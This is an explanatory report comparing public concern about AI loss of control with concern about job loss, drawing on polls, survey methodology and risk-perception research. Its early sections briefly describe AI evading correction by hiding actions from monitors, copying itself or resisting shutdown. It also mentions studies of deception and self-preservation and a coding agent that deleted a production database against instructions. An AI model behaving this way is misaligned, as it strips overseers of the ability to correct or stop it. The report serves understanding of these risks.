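# How the public ranks loss of control of AI against unemployment, and whether concrete examples raise perceived risk

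## What loss of control and perceived risk mean

Job loss and loss of control are two of the dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) that pollsters often ask the public about. Job loss means that AI replaces human workers on a large scale. Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily correct or stop them. Some experts believe that loss of control could kill everyone on Earth, and few would say that of unemployment by itself. Yet in many surveys the public worries about loss of control no more than about job loss, and in some surveys less.

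This has several possible explanations. People may think that loss of control is unlikely, or they may picture something much milder than experts do. They may also be reporting how they feel when the pollster meant to ask how large the danger is. Knowing what experts mean by "loss of control" and what a survey question can measure helps to tell these explanations apart.

### How experts define loss of control

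The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, uses "loss of control" only for severe cases. In these, one or more general-purpose AI systems (systems that can do many kinds of task) "operate outside of anyone's control", and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), defined control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it behaves in unwanted ways.

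Bengio and colleagues reason that for such a scenario to occur, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives it the chance. A system with access to cloud computing has more such chances than a customer service chatbot. They concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that the systems of that time lacked the necessary abilities, though the relevant skills were improving.

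Other definitions are broader. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared several definitions and found no agreement among them. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Stix and colleagues give the example of a coding system that wiped an entire production database (the live data behind a working service) after its user had told it to change nothing. This arguably counts as loss of control under the European wording, but not under that of the *International AI Safety Report*, because people regained control easily. Even a well-informed person might therefore say that loss of control has already happened, or that it is far off, depending on the definition they have in mind.

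### Evading correction, ceding control and misuse

Researchers have studied active loss of control the most. In this case, an AI system evades correction. It might hide its actions from the people who monitor it, copy itself to other computers or resist a shutdown. It could do this without malice, because developers train AI systems on examples and cannot fully predict what the systems will learn. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A much more capable system with a similarly mistaken goal would be harder to correct, because staying switched on and gathering resources would help it reach almost any goal.

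In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation in AI systems. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a term they use to describe the strength and direction of the evidence, and they warn against reading it as a probability. Most of the studies took place in artificial settings, and the systems tested date from mid-2025 or earlier.

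Uuk and colleagues left out a slower route, in which people cede control by choosing to hand more and more decisions to AI, without any system having to rebel. A firm that has a person check every decision is slower than a rival that lets AI decide, so it drops the checks or loses business. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies and states serve people tolerably well largely because they depend on people's work. About 60% of US gross domestic product pays for labour, and consumer spending, which those wages largely finance, makes up around 70%. If AI does the work, money no longer goes mainly to workers, and they lose their influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits then has little reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could become irreversible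 and could plausibly end in human extinction.

This is an argument from incentives, and nobody has observed the whole chain. Much depends on redistribution. Kulveit and colleagues allow that people might stay rich through capital ownership or a basic income while their influence shrinks, which would be a loss of control without poverty. In this argument, job loss is a stage in loss of control, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise places the displacement of human labour on the path to gradual loss of control. A survey respondent who names jobs as the greater worry may therefore fear the early part of something an expert would classify as loss of control.

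In misuse, by contrast, a person stays in control and directs the AI to do harm, as when a criminal uses it to write malicious software. The word "anyone's" in Bengio and colleagues' definition excludes such cases, because a system controlled by a thief is still under someone's control. However, misuse and loss of control can overlap. The House of Lords Library, in a briefing for a January 2026 parliamentary debate, notes that people might deliberately design AI to be hard to control, either to cause harm or to protect the system from interference. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the case of people who choose to release a highly autonomous system. Such events start with a human decision and become loss of control once the person who made it can no longer reverse it.

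Existential risk refers to an outcome, either human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Loss of control might lead to that outcome or to something much less severe. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 described the result concretely enough to estimate the economic damage. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, and the others in outcomes such as engineered pandemics, damage to critical infrastructure, a large war or economic disruption. These counts don't measure how likely each outcome is, because they depend on what authors chose to write about. Stix and colleagues also admit that extinction may be over-represented because its cost is unusually easy to calculate.

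Even a permanent loss of control would not necessarily kill everyone. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, expects irrecoverable cases to vary in severity, with humanity marginalized in some of them. A catastrophe could also happen without a loss of control, for instance if a terrorist used an obedient AI system to help build a biological weapon.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that writers on AI loss of control also rarely define "control". Most of those writers mean control of the AI system. Chin and colleagues care more about whether people can set goals and reliably reach them. In their example, a farmer who cannot cook stays hungry however good the harvest. By their definition, people can lose some control through ordinary technology, and long have. If a survey asks about "losing control of AI" without defining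 it, one respondent may think of a machine that refuses to shut down and another of spending too much of the evening on their phone.

### What counts as job loss

"AI will take jobs" has an equally wide range of meanings. The mildest is that AI takes over work in particular occupations while the rest of the labour market carries on as before. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online freelance platform, where writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Studies of Denmark and the United States found no link between AI and overall employment, although other research found falling employment among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations.

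Mass unemployment, by contrast, means that a large part of the workforce is looking for work and cannot find it. It can be temporary. Earlier waves of automation caused severe hardship for the workers they displaced, but real wages rose strongly for many people in the longer term.

In permanent displacement, AI does nearly all tasks more cheaply than people can, and too few new jobs for humans appear. The official unemployment rate could understate this change, since statisticians generally count people as unemployed only if they are looking for work, which leaves out those who have given up. Economists disagree about whether anything like this will happen, largely because they disagree about how broadly capable AI will become and whether it will create new kinds of work as it removes old ones.

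Bengio and colleagues report an often-repeated estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies are highly exposed to general-purpose AI. Exposure means that AI could perform or assist with tasks in those jobs, so the figure is not an estimate of job losses, and an exposed worker may end up with higher pay. Poll results also depend on whose job the pollster asks about, because a person can expect millions of others to lose their jobs and still feel safe in her own.

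### Four ways to ask about a risk

Perceived risk is a person's own judgement of how likely a danger is, how bad it would be, or both. Pollsters can measure it in at least four ways. Likelihood is the chance that the event will happen, ideally within a stated period. Severity is how bad the event would be if it happened. Concern is how worried a person says she is, which mixes likelihood, severity and feeling. Salience is how prominent the issue is in her mind compared with other issues.

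Take an invented respondent, a bookkeeper called Maria, who answers a question of each type about both risks.

| Measure | Question | Job loss | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | How likely is this in the next 20 years? | 70% | 10% |
| Severity | If it happened, how bad would it be, from 0 to 10? | 7 | 10 |
| Concern | How worried are you about it? | Very worried | Very worried |
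| Salience | What are the most important problems facing the country? | Names it third, after prices and health care | Does not name it |

Maria's answers are consistent. She thinks job loss is much more likely and loss of control much worse, so when a pollster asks only how worried she is, she happens to be about equally worried about both. When nobody prompts her, she thinks of prices, her mother's hospital appointment, and then the software that already does part of her work. She doesn't think of loss of control, although she would tick it at once on a list of AI dangers. An editor could draw two opposite but accurate headlines from her answers.

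Experts make a similar distinction between the first two measures. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control as a risk of uncertain likelihood and potentially extreme severity, so an expert who calls it the most severe danger from AI may still think it unlikely.

### Reading a survey or an experiment

Most questions about concern or severity use a rating scale, such as "not at all worried" to "extremely worried" or 0 to 10. The answers are in order, but the distances between them are uncertain, so an 8 does not mean twice as much worry as a 4. The top of the scale also limits how much worry people can report. Someone who rates job loss 7 and loss of control 10 might have rated loss of control 1,000 on a scale with no upper limit.

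The way researchers summarise the answers can change which risk ranks first. Suppose everyone in a sample rates their worry about job loss at 6, while 30% rate their worry about loss of control at 10 and the other 70% rate it at 3. Job loss then has the higher average, at 6 against 5.1. But if the researchers report the share of people who answered 9 or 10, loss of control ranks first, at 30% against 0%.

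A survey questions only a sample of the population, and a different sample would have given slightly different results. A confidence interval is a range around the result that expresses this uncertainty. For a simple random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* gives some answer, the usual 95% interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) to either side. With 1,000 people and a result of 52%, that is roughly 3 percentage points, giving an interval from 49% to 55%. If researchers repeated the survey many times and calculated a new interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure. If 52% of people in one such survey are worried about jobs and 50% in another are worried about loss of control, the difference is too small to establish which worry is more common. When the same people answer both questions, researchers should calculate an interval for the difference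 between the two results. These intervals don't account for errors caused by a confusing question or by a sample that leaves out part of the population.

To find out whether a description of a risk changes people's answers, researchers need an experiment. They might take 1,000 people and let a computer decide by chance who reads a one-line statement about loss of control and who reads a concrete example, a particular case that shows what it would look like. This is random assignment. Because chance alone makes the groups, they should be much alike in age, politics and earlier fears about AI, and the researchers can credit the text with any gap in the answers that is too large to be luck. With 500 people in each group and about half of them worried, the margin on that gap is roughly 6 percentage points, so an experiment of this size can easily miss a small effect. (Researchers call the group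 that reads the plain version the control group, a use of the word that has nothing to do with controlling AI.)

Comparing people who have read about AI accidents with people who have not would be weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, because people who were already worried may seek out such news. However, random assignment does not make a sample representative of the country. An experiment on volunteers from an online panel can show that a text raised concern among those volunteers, but the wider public might react differently.

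## How people rank loss of control against unemployment

In US surveys from October 2025 to October 2026, job loss ranks well ahead of loss of control in some, a few points ahead in others, and no higher in the rest. The difference depends largely on which kind of loss of control the pollster described. Nearly as many people see a high risk of humans becoming unable to make decisions without AI as see a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs, but only about half as many see a high risk of human extinction.

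### Ratings of 16 concerns in October 2025

Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes studies and online tools about reasoning, asked 403 people in the United States to rate 16 concerns about AI, an unusually long list that included job loss (Travis M., *Study Report*). Participants saw the concerns one at a time, in random order, and rated each from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). About half of them also read longer descriptions with examples, which made little difference to the ratings.

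Job loss ranked fourth, ceding control seventh and superintelligence thirteenth. Every participant read a one-sentence definition of each. Job loss meant "the large-scale replacement of human labor by automated AI systems". Ceding control meant AI running more and more parts of society, with "humans having less agency and less control over decision-making and the future". Superintelligence was a "hypothetical scenario" in which an AI far surpasses human abilities and "gains the power to shape civilization, potentially in ways harmful to humanity".

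None of these three sentences mentions anyone dying. The word "hypothetical" may also have lowered the rating for superintelligence, since the definition of job loss has no similar word. Travis M. suggests that superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems, which came last, were the most speculative items on the list. Their low ratings may therefore reflect doubt that these things will happen, though we can't confirm that from a question about concern.

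The ranks make the gaps look larger than they are. One reader estimated from the study's chart that job loss averaged about 2.8 and ceding control between 2.5 and 2.7. Superintelligence ranked one place above low-quality AI content, which averaged 2.24, so its average must be between 2.24 and roughly 2.5. Job loss therefore leads ceding control by 0.1 to 0.3 points and superintelligence by about 0.3 to 0.6. A lead of 0.2 would result if one participant in five rated job loss a single step higher, say "extremely" instead of "moderately" concerned, and everyone else rated the two equally.

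A concern's rank also depends on what else is on the list. Only concentration of power and autonomous weapons ranked between job loss and ceding control. Without those two items, the same ratings would have put ceding control fifth, directly behind job loss. Autonomous weapons are arguably a form of loss of control, since the definition described weapons that kill "without meaningful human oversight".

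With 403 participants, a lead of 0.1 could easily be luck. Travis M. warns that the confidence intervals of many neighbouring concerns overlap, and advises against reading too much into their order. A better test is an interval for the difference between two ratings. Suppose that the ratings of each concern have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers spread around their average) of 1.2, which is plausible for a scale like this. Suppose also that the two ratings have a correlation of 0.48, the average across all pairs of concerns in the study. (A correlation of 0 means that the two ratings have no linear relationship, and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect step.) The margin on the difference is then

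1.96 × √(2 × 1.2² × (1 − 0.48) / 403) ≈ 0.12 points.

On these assumptions, the lead over superintelligence is too large to be luck, but the lead over ceding control may or may not be.

All 16 concerns were positively correlated with one another, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. People who worry a lot about AI taking jobs therefore tend to worry about AI taking control too, rather than forming a separate camp. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a report on a YouGov survey of 2,051 US adults on September 16–18, 2026, similarly says that people who thought AI was poised to take jobs were more pessimistic about other aspects of it.

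Clearer Thinking's participants came from Positly, its own online recruitment platform, and 74% of them claimed at least moderate knowledge of AI. A random sample of the country might rank the concerns differently, particularly those in the middle of the list, where a shift of a tenth of a point can move an item several places.

### National polls in autumn 2026

Two polls from the following autumn used probability-based panels, for which the pollster selects people at random instead of accepting volunteers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the first, a survey of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research on September 24–28. The pollsters asked how important various goals should be in the US government's approach to AI. About eight in ten people said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important, and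 about eight in ten said the same of protecting US workers. The survey has a margin of error of 2.9 points, so it couldn't have detected a lead of a point or two for either goal.

Respondents distinguished between goals, and they put both human control and the protection of workers near the top. Only about half gave such a high rating to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*.

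The problem someone most wants the government to address may not be the one she fears most. She might want it to protect workers because she thinks retraining or taxes would help, but be more frightened of a runaway AI that she thinks no government could stop. The Los Angeles Times article quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, whose first concern is job losses, including his own. He can picture a train of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. He also brings up the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and says that he has no means of controlling where AI is going. A pollster who asked only for his top worry would record job losses but not his worry about robots.

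The other poll, by ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos, asked about danger more directly. It surveyed 2,545 adults on October 9–13, 2026, about the risks that might come with the growth of AI. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. The figure was 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, 54% for growing economic inequality and 33% for human extinction.

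Sorted by the kind of loss of control that respondents had to judge, the results look like this:

| Kind of loss of control | Survey and measure | Loss-of-control item | Job-loss item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceding decisions | Travis M.: October 2025, 403 US adults; concern, 0 to 4 | "humans having less agency and less control over decision-making and the future": 7th of 16, about 2.5 to 2.7 | "large-scale replacement of human labor": 4th of 16, about 2.8 |
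| Ceding decisions | ABC News: October 9–13, 2026, 2,545 US adults; "high risk" | "people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI": 62% | "elimination of many jobs": 65% |
| Ceding decisions or AI escaping control | Labow: September 24–28, 2026, 2,140 US adults; extremely or very important government priority | "keeping AI under human control": about 80% | "protecting U.S. workers": about 80% |
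| AI escaping control | CBS News: September 16–18, 2026, 2,051 US adults; worry | AI models "will act on their own to harm people": most people | AI taking jobs: "wide concern" |
| AI gaining power over humanity | Travis M.: as above | Superintelligence: 13th of 16, about 2.2 to 2.5 | 4th of 16, about 2.8 |
| Extinction | ABC News: as above | "human extinction": 33% | 65% |

The two ABC rows are the most useful for judging the effect of wording, because they share a pollster, dates and answer format. Job loss leads by 3 points when the other item is about decisions and by 32 points when it is about extinction.

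### What people may have understood by control

The 62% probably overstates how many people fear ceding control in the sense that experts discuss, because the ABC item could also attract people who worry about losing skills. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with citizens losing their influence. A student who can no longer plan an essay without a chatbot has lost some ability to decide without AI, but no machine has gained authority over her. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque whom the Los Angeles Times also quotes, has a similar worry about skills. She fears that AI can make people lazy because it hands them information they would otherwise have to research.

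The AP-NORC poll's wording, "keeping AI under human control", is broader still. It could cover a rogue system, software that decides whom to hire, or drones that choose their own targets, and the pollster would count all these worries together. This may partly explain why human control ranks level with jobs in this poll but below jobs in the Clearer Thinking study, which splits similar worries across several items.

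The 3-point lead for job loss in the ABC poll is also fragile. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a reprint by The Pulse of NH that includes details of the method, notes that several questions went to only half of the sample. If 30% of respondents saw a high risk in one of the two items but not the other, the margin of error on the gap would be about 2 points with the full sample answering both items, and about 3 with only half. The lead would be just large enough to detect in the first case and borderline in the second.

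The wording of the job-loss item also matters, because an economy can lose many jobs and gain others. But only 13% of the ABC respondents saw a big chance of AI creating many new jobs, and 52% saw little or no chance of it, so many of the 65% were probably thinking of a lasting loss of work.

### "High risk" and "concerned"

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That is 40 points more than the share who saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC poll two weeks later. Public fear is unlikely to have fallen that much so quickly, so differences between the questions probably explain most of the gap.

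The Quinnipiac and ABC questions differ in several ways. Respondents can agree with "could potentially threaten" if they think the threat is merely possible, and a threat to survival can fall short of extinction. Maria, the invented bookkeeper who was very worried about loss of control but gave it only a 10% chance, would fit easily among Quinnipiac's 73% but might not be among ABC's 33%.

The 73% also adds two answers together. Only 38% of people were "very concerned", and another 35% were "somewhat concerned". The stronger answer alone is close to the ABC figure. (The match may be partly a coincidence. The Czech news site behind iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* describes the ABC answers as "high or very high" risk, which suggests that ABC's "high risk" may combine two answers as well.)

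An earlier poll used the softer form of question to ask about job loss. In August 2025, 71% of Americans polled by Reuters and Ipsos said they were concerned about AI "putting too many people out of work permanently", according to a Reuters story in the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld. *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* (Davis, 2025) gives the sample as 4,446 adults, who answered online over six days. The phrase "too many" makes concern easy to express, because hardly anyone wants too many people to be out of work, but "permanently" makes the outcome more extreme than the loss of many jobs.

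Among people who say they are concerned, permanent job loss and a threat to human survival are about level, at 71% and 73%, but among people who see a high risk, job loss leads by 65% to 33%. The first comparison is weaker because it combines samples from two pollsters, taken 13 months apart, while the second comes from a single poll. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reports that concern was growing by the end of those 13 months.

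The softer question, which asks whether people are "concerned", is better for measuring how many would take a warning about extinction seriously, since people can take even a small chance of a catastrophe seriously. But pollsters shouldn't use it to measure how many people expect extinction to happen.

### Whether people care more about jobs

Some of these surveys found more public concern about job loss than about loss of control, and none put loss of control clearly ahead. The difference was clearest in October 2026, when twice as many people saw a high risk of job loss as saw a high risk of extinction. Job loss also ranked above superintelligence in October 2025, by about half a point or less on a five-step scale. It ranked slightly above ceding decisions to AI in both years, but chance might explain that difference. As government priorities, job loss and loss of control were level in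 September 2026.

These surveys are too few and too different to show whether the gap narrowed between 2025 and 2026. The Clearer Thinking researchers asked members of an online panel to rate their concern, while the later pollsters asked random samples about risks and priorities. Differences in the results could therefore come from the methods as well as from any change in opinion.

Job loss was rarely the greatest worry either. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025 it came second, behind political chaos, and in the ABC poll it came behind hacking. In the Clearer Thinking study, the three concerns above it all involved people using AI against other people: misinformation, scams and manipulation, and authoritarian control.

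Polls that compare misuse with AI acting on its own have found that misuse worries people more. When the Quinnipiac University Poll made respondents choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News found that most people worried about AI models harming people on their own, and that even more worried about people using the models to harm others. The hacking item in the ABC poll covers both kinds of threat, so some of the 73% who saw a high risk may have been thinking of criminals using AI, and others of an AI system acting alone. Jobs can therefore rank first in a poll because it didn't ask about misuse.

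Party affiliation affects how many people worry about AI more than it affects which risks worry them most. In the ABC poll, 68% of Democrats, 63% of independents and 55% of Republicans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to decide without AI. The shares who saw a high risk of extinction were about 30 points lower in each group, at 40%, 34% and 24%. YouGov found a similar political divide in September 2026, when 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans described the risks of AI as very serious. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on the two government priorities in the AP-NORC poll.

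Among Americans under 50, 67% saw a high risk of losing the ability to make decisions without AI, 5 points above the figure for all adults. In the Clearer Thinking study, people who described themselves as more spiritual were also more concerned about superintelligence, with a correlation of 0.20, which accounts for only 4% of the variation in the answers.

All these job-loss questions are about society as a whole, and people tend to worry less about themselves. Before they saw the list of 16 concerns, 55% of Clearer Thinking's participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and only 35% about its effects on their own lives. Workers in the CBS survey tended to expect fewer jobs overall, but more of them expected AI to make their own work easier than harder. If pollsters asked people about losing their own jobs, job loss might well fall below ceding control in the ranking.

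The respondents in all these polls were also American. Losing a job in the United States often means losing health insurance too, so people in countries with state-funded health care and generous unemployment benefits might rank job loss lower.

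## Judging how likely a risk is and how bad it would be

A question about concern mixes likelihood with severity, so two people can rank loss of control low for opposite reasons. For example, two hypothetical people, Anna and Ben, might both say they are slightly concerned about losing control of AI. Anna believes it would kill millions but puts the chance at 1%. Ben thinks it will probably happen, but he pictures a program that ignores its instructions for an afternoon until somebody switches off the server.

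Anna and Ben would need different information to change their minds. Anna already knows how deadly a loss of control could be, so she would worry more only if she came to think it more likely. Ben already expects it to happen but hasn't considered that anyone might die, so he would worry more if he learned that people could.

### A worked example

Suppose a respondent gives mass job loss a 60% chance and a severity of 30, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 100 (the worst outcome the scale allows). She gives loss of control a 10% chance and a severity of 40, because she imagines a long spell of disruption. One way to combine the two judgements is to multiply them:

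- job loss: 0.60 × 30 = 18
- loss of control: 0.10 × 40 = 4

She then learns that a loss of control could kill a large part of humanity and raises its severity to 100. Its score rises from 4 to 0.10 × 100 = 10, but job loss still ranks first with 18.

The order would change if she also put the chance of loss of control above 18%, or the chance of job loss below about 33%. Someone who had started at 20% for loss of control would go from 8 to 20 on learning about the deaths, and would now rank it first. If job loss is some number of times as likely as loss of control, loss of control ranks first only when it is rated more than that many times as bad. Here that number is six. Even if she thinks mass death is ten times as bad as mass unemployment, she can't rate it more than six times as bad, because the scale stops at 100, which is only 3.3 times the 30 she gave job loss.

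Learning about the deaths might also change how likely she thinks the risk is. Her 10% covered everything she would call a loss of control, including mild cases. If she gives a deadly case a 2% chance and a mild one 8%, her total is 0.02 × 100 + 0.08 × 40 = 5.2, barely more than before.

Real people need not multiply at all. The table shows what happens to the same numbers under some other rules.

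| How she combines the two numbers | Job loss (60%, 30) | Loss of control, mild (10%, 40) | Loss of control, deadly (10%, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies them | 18 | 4 | 10 |
| Averages them | 45 | 25 | 55 |
| Looks only at likelihood | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Looks only at severity | 30 | 40 | 100 |

Only the respondent who averages likelihood and severity changes her ranking when she learns about the deaths. Averaging is a poor way to compare risks, since an impossible event with a severity of 100 would score 50, but someone answering a survey quickly may do something like it. Others may ignore anything that seems too unlikely, however bad it would be.

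Even experts disagree widely about how likely a loss of control is. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, quoted in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), some consider it implausible within the next several years and others consider it likely.

### Surveys that asked about both parts

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 400 registered US voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 scenarios. Participants used sliders to rate how likely each scenario was in the next decade or two, from 0% to 100%, and its impact on society, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Three of the scenarios were existential: an AI that takes over from the world's governments and rules in a way most people reject, the collapse of civilisation, and human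 extinction.

Voters and researchers agreed on the general pattern. Both thought the existential scenarios much less likely than the other risks, and much more damaging. The size of the gap is hard to picture from the published coefficients. If these are differences in log-odds, as is usual for this type of statistical model, a typical risk at 60 on both sliders would correspond to an existential one at about 25% for likelihood and 80 for impact. Multiplying would then put the existential risk behind, at 20 against 36. (The starting point of 60 is only an illustration.)

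Voters also rated the risks as a whole as both more likely and more severe than the researchers did, and they thought the existential risks in particular were more likely. However, the voter sample was small. After being weighted to resemble the electorate, its 396 usable responses carry about as much information as a random sample of 140.

The scenario closest to job loss was a major disruption of the economy, in which many skills become obsolete and some people lose their jobs. No scenario described a loss of control without stating the consequences. The question about extinction stated the outcome, and the one about collapse mentioned mass famine, so respondents didn't have to infer that people might die. The study therefore shows that voters consider such outcomes grave when a researcher describes them, but it can't show what voters picture when they hear only that humans might "lose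 control".

A German survey, reported in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), comes closer to that question. In it, 1,100 people rated short statements about what AI will do in ten years' time. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements, chosen at random, on six-point scales that the researchers converted to run from −100 to +100. A likelihood of +18 is therefore slightly on the "will happen" side of the midpoint, not an 18% chance.

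*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that adds the views of 119 academic AI experts, gives the exact questions. For risk, respondents rated how risky the development would be "for yourself personally". For value, they were asked to assume that it comes true and say whether that would be positive or negative. Value comes closest of the survey's measures to severity, because it takes the event as given.

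| "In 10 years, AI …" | Likelihood | Personal risk | Value if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "can no longer be controlled by humans" | +18.1 | +57.2 | −45.8 |
| "makes independent decisions that affect our lives" | +33.6 | +52.8 | −28.7 |
| "destroys many jobs" | +45.7 | +48.7 | −33.5 |
| "threatens my professional future" | −17.8 | +15.1 | −27.7 |
| "destroys humanity" | −19.8 | +42.3 | −43.4 |

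The German public thought job losses much more likely than uncontrollable AI, but uncontrollable AI somewhat worse. Each statement received only about 230 ratings. If answers to these statements varied as much as answers did on average, the margin of error on the gap between two statements is about 12 points for likelihood and 10 for risk and value. The 28-point gap in likelihood is well above its margin and the 12-point gap in value is just above, but the 8.5-point gap in personal risk could be due to chance.

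These respondents thought loss of control would be harmful, but they would rank it below job loss mainly because it seems less likely. Oddly, the last row of the table shows that they rated the destruction of humanity no worse than an AI that nobody can control, and gave it a lower personal risk, although it would certainly kill them. The number of deaths may have had little effect on their ratings, or they may have refused to take the statement seriously. Brauner and colleagues warn that rapid ratings of many brief statements capture quick impressions and little careful thought.

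Across the 71 statements, average likelihood and average risk were nearly unrelated, with a correlation of 0.15, which is too weak to distinguish from chance. AI making political decisions, for example, got a likelihood of −17 and a risk of +63. People therefore didn't generally lower their risk ratings for things they thought unlikely, though they may have done so for the destruction of humanity, which they gave a moderate risk.

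The experts in the follow-up disagreed with the public about how likely uncontrollable AI is and how bad job losses would be. They gave uncontrollable AI a likelihood of −24, about 42 points below the public's figure, but thought it would be about as bad if it happened (−51). They thought job losses were at least as likely as the public did, but rated them neutral (+3), while the public rated them −33.5. Most of the experts worked in Germany, and only about 25 rated each statement, so differences of less than about 25 points mean little.

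*Appendix C*, part of a 2019 report on 2,000 Americans' views of AI, multiplies the perceived likelihood of each of 13 AI problems by how important people thought it was to manage, which isn't the same as how severe it would be. Technological unemployment scored 1.56. "Value alignment", which means keeping an AI system's aims in line with human values, scored 1.54, and the failure of critical AI systems scored 1.36. Likelihood largely determined the order, because it ranged from 55% to 69% while the importance scores ranged only from 2.47 to 2.62.

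In the same survey, people rated the impact of 15 global dangers. They gave harmful consequences of AI a likelihood of 45% and an impact of 2.29, compared with 49% and 3.04 for weapons of mass destruction. Americans therefore thought the two were about equally likely, but that weapons would be much worse. The question didn't define "harmful consequences", so some people may have been thinking of biased hiring software.

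More recently, 272 experts rated the severity and likelihood of AI risks within their own fields for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They then chose the three risks, out of all 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth by concern but only 20th by severity. Some of the difference may arise because only specialists rated each risk's severity, while all the experts could vote on concern. Still, even experts' lists of top concerns don't reliably rank outcomes by how bad they would be.

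### Dread and unknown risks

Older research suggests that likelihood and severity are only part of what makes a danger feel serious. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, how new it is and how severe the consequences are. Many of the ratings rose and fell together. According to *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?*, researchers have repeatedly found that three underlying factors account for this pattern: "dread risk", "unknown risk" and the number of people exposed. Slovic reviewed this work in *Perception of risk* (1987), a *Science* article intended to help officials anticipate how the public would respond to hazards.

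A risk is high in dread if people fear it, cannot control it, expect it to be fatal and potentially catastrophic, and don't choose to take it. According to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a risk is also dreaded more if its harm falls unfairly, threatens future generations or is hard to reduce. A risk is high on the unknown factor if it is unfamiliar, hard to observe and slow to take effect. Sacramento State's *Honors 101*, a course page based on Slovic's work, lists nuclear power as a dreaded risk and X-rays as one that people don't dread. It lists genetically engineered food as an unknown risk and bees as a familiar one.

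On this account, people should worry a great deal about loss of control. Experts describe it as uncontrollable by definition, potentially fatal to everyone and imposed on people who never agreed to it. It is also new and difficult to observe. *High impact low probability events*, a review of research on rare disasters, says that people perceive events high in both dread and unknown risk as highly threatening, even though such events are unlikely. (Its authors apply this to disasters in general, and not to AI.)

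However, "uncontrollable" in Slovic's sense means that the people exposed can't protect themselves, which is also true of many job losses. An office worker can't stop her employer from buying software that does her work. She didn't choose the risk, she may find it unfair that the owners profit, and she can do little to reduce it. Job loss therefore has several traits of a dreaded risk. Mass death is the clearest difference between job loss and loss of control as experts describe it. If people don't picture anyone dying, they have much less reason, under Slovic's theory, to dread loss of control more than job loss.

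### Whether people dread a loss of control

The German ratings support part of the prediction. AI that humans can no longer control ranked eighth of the 71 statements for personal risk, well above the average rating of +34.7, while the destruction of many jobs ranked 18th. Brauner and colleagues also asked what the main focus in governing AI should be, and 45% chose human control and supervision, compared with 13% for transparency, the next most popular answer. However, protecting jobs wasn't an option, so these answers can't show that people would put control ahead of work.

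Fatal consequences raised the ratings much less than the theory would suggest. The destruction of humanity came 28th for personal risk, almost level with AI deciding who gets an important loan. The US polls in which job loss ranks far ahead of extinction are consistent with this. In research by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, published in 2025, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain were more concerned about immediate risks such as job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, according to DIZH, a digitalisation initiative of Zurich's universities.

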